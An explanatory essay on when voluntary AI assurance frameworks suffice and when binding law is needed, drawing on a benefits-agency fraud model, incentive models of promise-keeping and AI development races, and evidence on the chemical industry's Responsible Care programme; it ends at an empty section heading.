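# When AI assurance frameworks are enough and when binding law is needed

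## What assurance frameworks are and what legal force adds

An assurance framework is a set procedure that an organisation follows to assess, document, approve and check a risky activity, so that others can have confidence in it. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a document or an organisation. Banks apply such procedures to their lending models, chemical plants to their emissions, and government departments and AI companies to their algorithms.

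Some frameworks rest on binding law, which sets duties by statute or regulation and gives a body the power to investigate breaches and impose consequences. Others rest on soft law, which states what organisations ought to do but which no court or regulator can directly enforce. Soft law is the usual form in AI. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, researchers at Arizona State University report counting 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, of which only about 30% publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Newer rules follow a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law in places that host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). The study coded what the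 rules require and did not measure whether they change behaviour, which is harder to establish.

### One model, from screening to audit

Suppose a benefits agency builds a model that ranks new claims by their likelihood of fraud, so that staff can check the highest-ranked claims before paying them. This hypothetical agency's procedure mostly follows the order that the Australian Government sets for its own agencies in *AI use case impact assessment*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning in a similar way, to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit.

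The procedure starts with risk screening. While the model is still being designed, the project manager answers a short set of questions about what the model will do and whom it will affect. A brief note records the screening and places the project under the framework, probably as high-risk. Colleagues who see the note could object, but claimants could not because they don't know the project exists.

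Next, the project team writes an impact assessment with the agency's lawyers and privacy staff. The assessment covers wider effects on equality, privacy and people who need the money this week. It lists safeguards and rates the risk before and after them. The lawyers can object, and good ones will, but they answer to the chief executive, who wants the savings.

Then the data scientists test the model on real or past claims and write up the results. A serious test can reveal a lot. DWP, for example, sends caseworkers a mixture of requests that the model flagged and requests drawn at random, without telling them which is which. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as the random draw, according to the fairness assessment for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). DWP also compared how often the model flagged different groups of claimants and how often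 caseworkers then confirmed the suspicion. The model flagged some age groups more often and was right about them less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although caseworkers turned down the two groups' flagged requests at the same rate. DWP had enough data to measure only one of the nine legally protected characteristics, age. Inside an agency, only people with the skill to read a report like this could object to it.

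A board or a senior executive signs off and records the decision in the minutes. The US Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get something changed. The invented agency's board has the standing but may lack the expertise, while its data scientists have the expertise but may lack the standing. In the real case, DWP weighed the disparities itself, judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, and promised to retrain it.

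The agency adds the model to an internal register and, if its rules require it, to a public one, where outsiders can first see it. The public record of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* gives the model's purpose, the responsible official and the safeguards. DWP withholds the scale of use, the architecture and nearly everything about the training data, under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Publishing these details could help fraudsters, but without them a critic has little to assess. A claimant can appeal against a refused payment in the ordinary way but has no separate way to challenge the model. The caseworker does not know that a model made the referral, so cannot tell the claimant.

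After launch, operations staff monitor the model and report to the board at least once a year on whether it still works as intended. At this stage, frontline staff who keep seeing bad flags are the most likely to object. Finally, an auditor who did not build the model examines whether the agency followed its procedure and whether the model does what the documents claim. DWP's auditors have included the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimated that the model had saved £4.4 million since May 2022, and noted that DWP first published detailed fairness results in July 2025. Members of Parliament had raised concerns about vulnerable claimants.

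### Internal review, third-party audit and certification

People use "audit" for several quite different things, and the differences matter for how much confidence an outsider should take from one.

In an internal review, the organisation's own staff do the checking. They can see everything and fix problems before launch, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that outsiders do not regard such reviews as credible or independent. Self-policing is the broader practice of an organisation looking for its own violations, correcting them and sometimes reporting them.

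A third-party audit is an examination by an outside body against stated criteria, even if the audited organisation chooses and pays that body, as it very often does. The term is used loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system as a third party, which would include a colleague from another department. An outside auditor also needs access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public information rarely supports meaningful assurance, and that AI developers who do grant access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessor's findings.

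ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process or system meets specific requirements. A certificate has no legal force of its own. The international standard that defines these terms, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, states that such assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

All three exist for AI, but only in a limited form. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these findings partly reflect how young the research field is. The market looks similar. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party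 AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the quality of existing certifications for AI assurance skills was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation with national accreditation, which is how certifiers are themselves checked.

### The ladder of bindingness

The benefits agency could run the same seven steps, with the same forms, under six different kinds of rule. The kind of rule determines who can demand to see the forms, what happens if the agency skips a step, and how easily the whole process can be scrapped.

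| Rung | Power to demand information | Price of a breach | What a harmed person can do under the rule | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | None | Bad publicity | Complain in public | The organisation, without notice |
| Industry code | Whatever the members agreed to | Expulsion, lost contracts | Complain to the industry body | The members, or any one of them by leaving |
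| Policy mandate | Central government, over its own agencies | Internal discipline | Complain, with no right to enforce | The government, by a new instruction |
| Supervisory guidance | The supervisor, through powers it already holds | Nothing for the departure itself | Usually nothing | The supervisor, by letter |
| Statutory duty | A regulator or court | Fines and orders | Complain to the regulator; sue, where the statute allows it | The legislature, by a public vote |
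| Licence | The licensing body, before the activity starts | Loss of permission to operate | Much as under a statutory duty | The legislature, by a public vote |

At the lowest level of assurance, an organisation sets the standards it is judged against. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI companies design their own commitments, define the risks, select the evaluation criteria and revise the text unilaterally. Government involvement does not by itself move a pledge above this level. In June 2026 a US executive order asked developers to submit unreleased models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* classes the order as soft law because companies can decline. The order also rules out mandatory licensing.

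An industry code adds a shared text and some peer pressure. But it yields "a floor that binds only the signatories" (*Beyond Training*, 2026), and the firm that most needs a minimum standard can decline to sign.

A policy mandate is an instruction that binds public agencies through the government's chain of command but gives outsiders no right to enforce it. If the benefits agency skips its impact assessment, a minister can hold the agency's head accountable. But a claimant whom the model wrongly flagged cannot use the mandate to sue over the missing assessment, though they may have a claim under discrimination or privacy law.

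Supervisory guidance is unusual because a regulator with real powers tells firms what good practice looks like but says it does not intend to punish them for departing from it. The Federal Reserve's letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the US bank regulators' 2011 guidance on models, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. *Bulletin 2021-8* (2021), from the OCC, another of the bank regulators, confirms that supervisory guidance lacks the force and effect of law.

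A statutory duty can require an organisation to send its assurance paperwork to a body that can act on it. The EU AI Act classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 27, as the European Commission publishes it, an organisation that has carried out the required impact assessment must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The invented model arguably counts as high-risk, because the Commission's *Essential Services* page includes systems for determining whether beneficiaries are legitimately entitled, although this model only chooses whom a human will check. The wider term "statutory backing" covers any law that makes an assurance step compulsory, or that punishes failure to take it or false statements about it.

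A licensing requirement shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which must satisfy an authority and receive its explicit approval before using the model. Under every weaker form of oversight, the agency may start using the model and leave others to find fault with it.

The ladder ranks legal force, not effect. A policy mandate from a finance ministry that controls the budget may well have more effect than a statute whose regulator has no staff. The lower rungs can also have legal consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when an organisation reports publicly under a voluntary international framework, it creates a record that a court can read as evidence of due care. Presumably, a bad record can also count against the organisation.

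### Arguments for soft law and for statute

Defenders of soft law argue that people who understand the technology can write such rules quickly, amend them when they turn out to be wrong, and apply them across borders. They value speed because they doubt that legislation can keep pace with AI. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* also argues that no government could staff agencies to oversee every use of AI, so regulation should concentrate on uses where failure can kill people, such as self-driving cars.

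The first argument for binding law is that AI developers have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the leading developers as competing on capability, speed and market share while also deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, argues that only hard law can prohibit abuses and give victims a remedy. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that delays a product for safety testing may lose customers to one that does not, unless the law imposes the same delay on both.

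Both cases are arguments about incentives, and both are plausible. Choosing between them takes evidence about what organisations did.

### How to tell whether a framework changed behaviour

A framework had an effect if the organisation acted differently than it would have without the framework. Researchers cannot observe what it would have done, so they look for a comparison group of similar organisations that the framework did not cover.

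In a hypothetical example, ten benefits agencies adopt a voluntary framework and ten do not. Before the framework exists, the future adopters wrongly flag 6% of honest claimants and the others wrongly flag 9%. Two years after adoption, the figures are 5% and 8%. Both groups have improved by one percentage point, so the estimated effect of the framework is (5 − 6) − (8 − 9) = 0. Comparing only the later figures would wrongly credit the framework with a three-point gain, because the adopters were already ahead by that much before it existed.

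This is a selection effect, the error of crediting a programme with good behaviour that its members would have shown anyway, or blaming it for problems they already had. Voluntary schemes often get too much credit because careful organisations find them easy to join. They can also get too much blame when agencies sign up after a scandal and so look worse than those that never needed to. Subtracting the starting figures, as above, removes a fixed difference between the groups. It does not help if the groups were already heading in different directions, and an agency fresh from a scandal would probably have improved anyway. The most convincing studies therefore use cases where the organisations did not choose whether to take part, such as a lottery or a law that applies to firms above a certain size and exempts slightly smaller ones.

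DWP's random sample is a good comparison group for testing whether the model finds fraud, but it cannot show whether the department's assurance procedure changed the department's conduct. The best hint of such a change is the promise to retrain the model after the fairness results came in, but even this is ambiguous, since DWP describes retraining as part of the model's normal maintenance.

The other trap is counting paperwork, because documents are easy to find and score. An organisation can adopt the offices, documents and procedures of compliance without changing the conduct they are meant to govern, which is known as symbolic compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) points out that identifying and assessing risks does not ensure that anyone avoids them. Even careful scoring has this problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*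 (2025) rated 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using public information up to the end of 2024. Such a score measures what a company can show, so it could miss work the company has not disclosed or give credit for a policy its engineers never read. Kim and colleagues, who tried out their own assurance procedure on two real systems, say they did not try to establish a causal link between the quality of a process and the outcomes of the system.

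For the benefits agency, the evidence to look for is fewer honest people waiting for their money, relative to similar agencies, rather than a fuller register.

A framework held up if it measurably changed conduct in ordinary years and the organisation kept following it when doing so went against its interests. It collapsed if the organisation then abandoned it, ignored it or removed its substantive requirements. Some frameworks fit neither description, either because nobody measured their effect or because following them never went against the organisation's interests.

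The invented agency might find its framework hard to follow if tests show that the model wrongly flags disabled claimants, a fix would take six months, and the minister has already announced the savings. If the agency had been catching such errors and now delays the launch, the framework has worked. The agency could instead scrap the procedure, launch with the assessment unfinished, or redefine "high-risk" so that the model no longer needs the board's approval. Redefinition is the hardest of these to spot because the agency still fills in every form.

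## Why an organisation keeps a promise nobody can enforce

When tests turn up a problem, the benefits agency has to weigh a six-month delay against whatever might happen if it launches anyway. A company that has made a voluntary promise faces the same kind of choice, usually with more money at stake. If the company cares only about money, it keeps a costly promise when

C < p(S + R) + D

C is the cost of keeping the promise, and p is the chance that someone discovers a breach. S is the legal penalty that follows discovery, and R is the loss of business or reputation. D is the expected cost of any legislation that the breach would bring closer. D already accounts for the chance that nobody discovers the breach, so p does not multiply it.

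Suppose keeping the promise costs a company $10 million. If the company breaks it, there is a 20% chance of discovery, which would cost $20 million in lost business. No law backs the promise, so S is zero, and no legislature is watching, so D is zero. Breaking the promise saves $10 million and costs $4 million on average (0.2 × $20 million), so the company breaks it. The table shows what a fine and more inspection would change, with C still at 10 and all amounts in $ millions.

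| Situation | p | S | R | Expected cost of breaking the promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, little checking | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 4 | Breaks it |
| Fine, little checking | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 8 | Breaks it |
| No fine, more inspection | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Exactly break-even |
| Fine and more inspection | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Keeps it |

So a law with a real fine can still fail because there are too few inspectors. A fine above $30 million would work here without extra inspection, but only if the company could pay it. If the company were worth $40 million, it could lose no more than that, and a 20% chance of losing everything costs only $8 million on average. No fine would then be large enough. This matters most for activities that could do more damage than the company could pay for.

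A company can also keep a promise without any law if customers are likely to notice a breach and leave. If C is close to zero, the company will keep its promise under almost any conditions, so its good behaviour in easy years is weak evidence of how it will behave in harder ones.

### The free-rider problem

The threat of legislation is an imperfect substitute for a legal penalty because it applies to a whole industry, while each company decides for itself whether to keep its promise.

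Suppose a new law would cost each company $100 million. If every company broke the promise, the chance of the law passing would rise by 50 percentage points, costing each company an expected $50 million. If only one company broke it, the chance would rise by just 2 points, so D for that company is $2 million. With the $4 million from lost business, the company expects to lose $6 million by breaking the promise. Keeping it would cost $10 million, so the company expects to be $4 million better off if it breaks the promise.

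Every other company can make the same calculation. If they all break the promise, each saves $10 million but expects to lose $54 million, so each can expect to be $44 million worse off than if all had kept it. This is the free-rider problem, because each company would like the others to pay for the restraint that protects them all.

Whether the promise holds depends heavily on the number of companies. If 25 equal companies share the blame, each accounts for 2 of the 50 points. If there are only five, each accounts for 10 points, D rises to $10 million, and breaking the promise costs more than keeping it. With these figures, the promise holds for up to eight companies and fails from nine. In practice, companies don't share the blame equally, since one scandal at a famous company may do more to bring about a law than twenty quiet breaches elsewhere. The threat of law should therefore work better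 on a few prominent companies than on many obscure ones, provided they believe it.

In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) describes the US chemical industry's voluntary programme as sustained by large firms with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont. Smaller firms, and those with only a sideline in chemicals, tended to stay out and benefit anyway.

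### Cleaning up just enough to avoid a law

So far this section has used D without explaining what determines it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models D as the result of citizens deciding whether a law is worth fighting for.

The model has three stages. First, the companies in a polluting industry choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Second, citizens see the result and decide whether to organise, which means learning what the pollution does to them, finding one another and agreeing on a strategy. If they organise, they and the companies lobby against each other, and the balance of pressure determines how much extra cleanup the law requires. Third, the companies produce and sell their goods, with costs that reflect both voluntary and required cleanup. The companies can reason backwards through these stages. They know how each possible law would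 affect their profits, so they can predict how the lobbying would go, and therefore how much voluntary cleanup would persuade citizens not to organise.

For example, suppose a law would bring citizens cleanup worth $60 million, and organising and lobbying for it would cost them $25 million. They would gain $35 million by campaigning. If the companies voluntarily provide cleanup worth $35 million, the law would add only $25 million, so citizens would no longer gain by campaigning for it.

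In the full model, the companies have to offer a bit more. Voluntary cleanup replaces only part of what a law would require, so if citizens fought for a law after the companies had already done some cleanup, the total cleanup would be greater, worth perhaps $66 million. Citizens would then gain 66 − 25 = $41 million by fighting, so the companies must offer that much to prevent it. Citizens end up with $41 million instead of $35 million, and the companies avoid both a lobbying battle and the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues prove that both sides gain from such pre-emption, as long as one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works.

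But pollution is also higher than it would have been under the law, because the companies delivered 41 instead of the 60 the law would have delivered. Citizens are better off only because they avoided the cost of fighting for the law. In the model, lobbying already makes rules weaker than would be best for society, and self-regulation can leave the outcome even further from that level.

Whether companies clean up voluntarily depends largely on how hard it is for citizens to organise. If organising takes more effort than the law is worth to them, citizens never will, and the companies have no reason to clean up. If it takes almost no effort, the companies would have to offer nearly as much as the law would impose, and they may prefer to lobby against the law instead. Voluntary cleanup happens between these extremes. This implies that public money to help citizens lobby could leave everyone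 worse off, by making it too expensive for companies to pre-empt the law. It also implies that pre-emption works over a wider range of conditions when companies can coordinate, since coordination deals with free riding. Maxwell and colleagues take this as a reason for competition authorities to let companies agree on voluntary cleanup.

The evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited them at the time. The study used the share of residents who belonged to conservation groups to measure the threat of a law in each state. Pollution might drive people to join such groups, so the study used two-stage least squares, a statistical method that accounts for this. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases.

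That is decent evidence of a link but weaker evidence about motive. A state with many conservationists probably also has customers and plant managers who care more about the environment, and those managers might have cut releases without fearing a law. The cuts were also not wholly voluntary. No law set a penalty for releasing the chemicals, but from 1987 federal law required public disclosure of toxic releases, and Maxwell and colleagues think this disclosure strengthened the threat of regulation in most states.

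#### When pre-emption serves the public

In the model, voluntary cleanup is irreversible. Companies build it into their equipment, sell an environmental group the right to dictate how they operate, or tie their brand to it too closely to back out. A factory owner is unlikely to remove new equipment after the campaign ends, but a company that has only published a policy can quickly rewrite it.

Citizens in the model also know exactly how much cleanup they are getting, though real citizens may not look closely. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. In one example, companies promised packaging with either 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half the industry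 or all of it took part. The number of companies taking part affected support for strict regulation more than the amount of recycled content they promised.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulations based on these results. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when the industry did nothing, in 4% when every company made a demanding promise, and in 16% when every company made an undemanding one. These figures rest on what people told researchers, and a real campaign could go differently. But if they are roughly right, an industry can get most of the political benefit while avoiding most of the cleanup, and the model's reassuring result for citizens no longer follows.

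The value of a voluntary programme also depends on what the government would have done otherwise, and is greater where no law was coming. In *Green Corporate Social Responsibility*, published in Resources, Lyon and Maxwell argue that self-regulation which prevents legislation usually benefits society, because dissatisfied consumer groups can still go to the legislature. They add that modest commitments by leading companies may persuade regulators to drop a tougher standard that would have been better. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) also finds mixed effects, using a model that includes boycotts. Activists gain from self-regulation and companies lose when there is no active regulator, but the reverse is true when there is one, and public rules may then arrive later.

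### One reputation for a whole industry

The figure for R depends on outsiders knowing which company broke its promise, and often they don't. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox calls this a "reputation commons", after a shared pasture that everyone uses and nobody has enough reason to look after. If a scandal costs an industry $200 million in business and the guilty company loses only $20 million of that, the company will count only the $20 million when it decides whether to keep its promise.

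A careful company can try to distinguish itself by publishing its own data. But outsiders can do little with the data unless competitors publish theirs too, and activists may even target the company because it gave them something to examine.

In 1989 the US chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, a set of codes of practice for its members. Membership had some value in itself, for instance as evidence of due care in court. But that protection appeals most to companies that expect to need it, so a scheme attracts the least desirable members, a result economists call adverse selection. Lenox and a colleague, Andrew King, found that although a few large, cleaner firms joined Responsible Care, it was generally the dirtier firms that did. They also found no sign that members cut toxic emissions faster than non-members. For its first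 decade the programme let members monitor themselves and had no history of expelling anyone.

Expelling members who do not comply may explain why some programmes avoid adverse selection. Lenox also describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a record of such expulsions. Four programmes are too few to establish the cause, and Lenox offers the explanation as speculation.

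Even a strict club can take away no more than the benefits of membership. Competition law stops members from boycotting a rival, fines would worry the competition authorities, and a member facing punishment can leave.

### Promises in an AI race

Competition raises C, since a cautious company can lose its market. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model this as a race between two developers for a large prize. At every step, each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster, in which the developer that took the risk loses everything.

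In the paper's main example, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Suppose it also brings a 60% chance of disaster. Two safe developers get half the prize each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster, which happens 40% of the time. Counting its extra speed, its payoff is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of the prize. Two unsafe developers split that payoff and get 0.3 each. The table gives the first developer's payoff, ignoring the small sums earned along the way.

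| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With these speeds, private and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In that range, a developer does better by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones. Above 78%, the danger to the developer itself is enough for safety to prevail. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by racing, and Han and colleagues regard penalties for risk-taking there as over-regulation. But a 30% chance of disaster looks acceptable only because the model counts developers' gains and losses and leaves out harm to the public.

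Han and colleagues then let developers make a pact before the race. The pact takes effect only if both sides agree. A developer can sign and then comply, cheat, or comply and punish a partner who cheats. It can also refuse, and either race openly or be safe anyway. Punishment slows the cheat and may slow the punisher too. The model has 100 developers, who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best.

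When punishment does little harm to the punisher and a lot to the cheat, developers who keep the agreement and punish those who break it come to dominate across much of the range where interests conflict. Refusing to sign gains a developer nothing, because the developers who comply and punish act safely only with partners who have also signed, and race against everyone else. When punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheating can survive. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

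The word "voluntary" in the title means that developers choose whether to sign. Those who sign and then cheat face a penalty, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the pact through legal contracts. The model also assumes that cheating is discovered. The paper is an argument for letting companies choose whether to bind themselves, which is different from trusting a promise that nobody enforces.

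Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers could sometimes hold back even without any penalty for racing. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate while two profit-maximising companies choose how fast to build more capable systems. Once the leading system gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

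Secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a company can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Compulsory disclosure might help even if the law set no limit on speed, as it may have done for toxic chemicals. But the companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else.

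Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a race of this kind in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people made unsafe moves, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just made an unsafe move.

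The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and company boards may behave differently from players in an experiment. Still, the result casts some doubt on the compliance test at the start of this section, which assumes that a higher expected loss always makes a breach less attractive. If companies behave like these players, seeing a rival keep its promise may do more good than a larger penalty.

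### Conscience and other omissions

Some markets have room for more than one winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI development for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social setting, including what users expect. Developers might also cooperate, for instance on shared safety benchmarks, which changes what each gains by cutting corners.

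All these models also treat a company as one decision-maker with one budget. In practice, the executive who saves $10 million this year may have left by the time a law passes, so D falls on a successor. That executive might therefore gain by breaking a promise that the company would do better to keep.

The largest omission from the compliance test is conscience. Some people keep a promise because they made it, or because their profession taught them that a decent engineer does not sign off an unsafe design. Conscience would be a separate term that is not multiplied by p, because it applies even when nobody is checking. In the first example, where breaking the promise saves $10 million and costs $4 million, conscience would have to be worth more than $6 million to the company. That is a lot to expect, but conscience would matter most when discovery is unlikely and fines deter least.

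Lenox is sceptical that companies will keep promises nobody can enforce, because shareholders can replace managers who spend money on other people's welfare, and competitors with lower costs can drive their companies out of business. Lenox allows an exception for closely held private companies whose owners accept lower returns. Some sociologists have more confidence in shame and shared norms, but Lenox reads the record of Responsible Care in the early 1990s as evidence that informal pressure did not keep poor performers out. That is only one industry's experience, and Lenox also counts safety in the nuclear power industry among the successes of self-regulation.

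Professional norms also belong to particular people who, like the benefits agency's data scientists, may lack the standing to stop a launch.

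## Companies that check their own compliance

A chemical company has good practical reasons to check itself, since its own staff and instruments can usually find a leak sooner and more cheaply than the government can. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points where gas might escape at its four Texas sites, which no visiting inspector could do.

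But a company that looks for violations creates evidence against itself. Opponents in court can demand the test results, and employees who know about a leak can report it. The brewer Coors audited its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have found on its own. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to audit themselves.

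A self-policing scheme is meant to get companies to check their own compliance anyway. They may have to report what they find to a trade association, a regulator, a certifier or a group of competitors.

Pollution is a good field for testing such schemes because of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which US factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987. It covers factories inside and outside each scheme and predates most of the schemes. But factories calculate their own figures, so a factory that reports carefully can appear to pollute more than one that doesn't.

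### Responsible Care and toxic releases

Members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's code, send their trade association a self-assessment every year, signed by the chief executive. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the code specified in its first decade. It contained over 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets, an approach one of the association's board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a member could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices.

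King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. This let them compare about 1,500 firms, 130 of which belonged to the scheme in 1990.

Across the industry, toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, but non-members made faster progress than members. After the code began, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that public pressure may have shifted to companies outside the scheme, in which case membership protected companies from that pressure.

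There are more innocent explanations. Members may have reported their releases more carefully, or already made the cheapest cuts. To control for fixed differences like these, King and Lenox tested whether companies changed after joining or leaving. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so the test had little data to draw on.

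Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, handled selection better. They followed 1,523 firms with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the code's effect from problems members already had when they joined, they needed an instrument, which is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant they are studying.

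Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found several instruments for Responsible Care membership in conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it is already doing some of what the code requires. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, because membership covers the whole company. If the code works, plants that join this way should become cleaner than similar plants whose owners had no such push. About a quarter of the sample belonged to companies with only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether a company had joined the trade association before the code existed.

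In the simple comparison, members' plants released about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than non-members' plants. When instrumental variables were used to correct for selection, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent harm was a selection effect. The corrected estimates did not show that membership reduced pollution either, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

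In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than at comparable plants. The average plant was cutting this pollution by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled about a year's reduction. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the same economists later estimated an average increase of 15.9% in toxicity-weighted pollution.

The method could go wrong because it assumes that what Dow, for example, learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. If it does, the Louisiana plant could improve without any help from the code. That error would make Responsible Care look better than it was, so it can't explain why the researchers found no benefit. Employee numbers are also a rough substitute for output, but other measures showed no reduction either.

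Responsible Care may still have calmed the public, which is what the industry most wanted. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. In the pre-emption model, companies have to clean up before the public will relax, but Responsible Care's members may have achieved this without cleaning up any more than they would have anyway.

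### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Responsible Care also covers plant safety, where its record looks better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate covers accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

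In the raw figures, members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research. The estimated benefit appears only after correcting for the tendency of more dangerous plants to join. The instrument this time was the share of a company's pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a higher share made the code's pollution pledge cheaper to sign but should have had little direct effect on accidents.

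The 69% figure is hard to believe. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, almost four times the rate at other plants. The model also gives a separate estimate for accidents that involved chemical processes or violations of safety rules related to the code. This estimate implies that members would have had 6.70 such accidents per 100 plants without the code, which is impossible if there were only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. The main estimates are also statistically significant only at the 10% level.

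A simpler method, which pairs members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, suggests that the code prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of a little under 30%. This estimate is more plausible, though the method can't account for unmeasured differences between the plants.

If the code did reduce accidents, the reason may be financial. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Companies can also reduce accidents by getting senior managers to focus on safety, which the code encouraged through plant audits, signed reports and meetings with other chief executives. Workers have an interest in helping. Reducing toxic releases more often requires expensive equipment, and some of the chemicals had no legal limits.

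Safety therefore has a lower C in the compliance test, C < p(S + R) + D. It also has a higher p, because a fatal explosion is hard to hide. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* that compulsory outside certification made no significant difference to accidents, so these advantages may have done more to reduce accidents than later refinements to the code.

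### Confessing to the regulator

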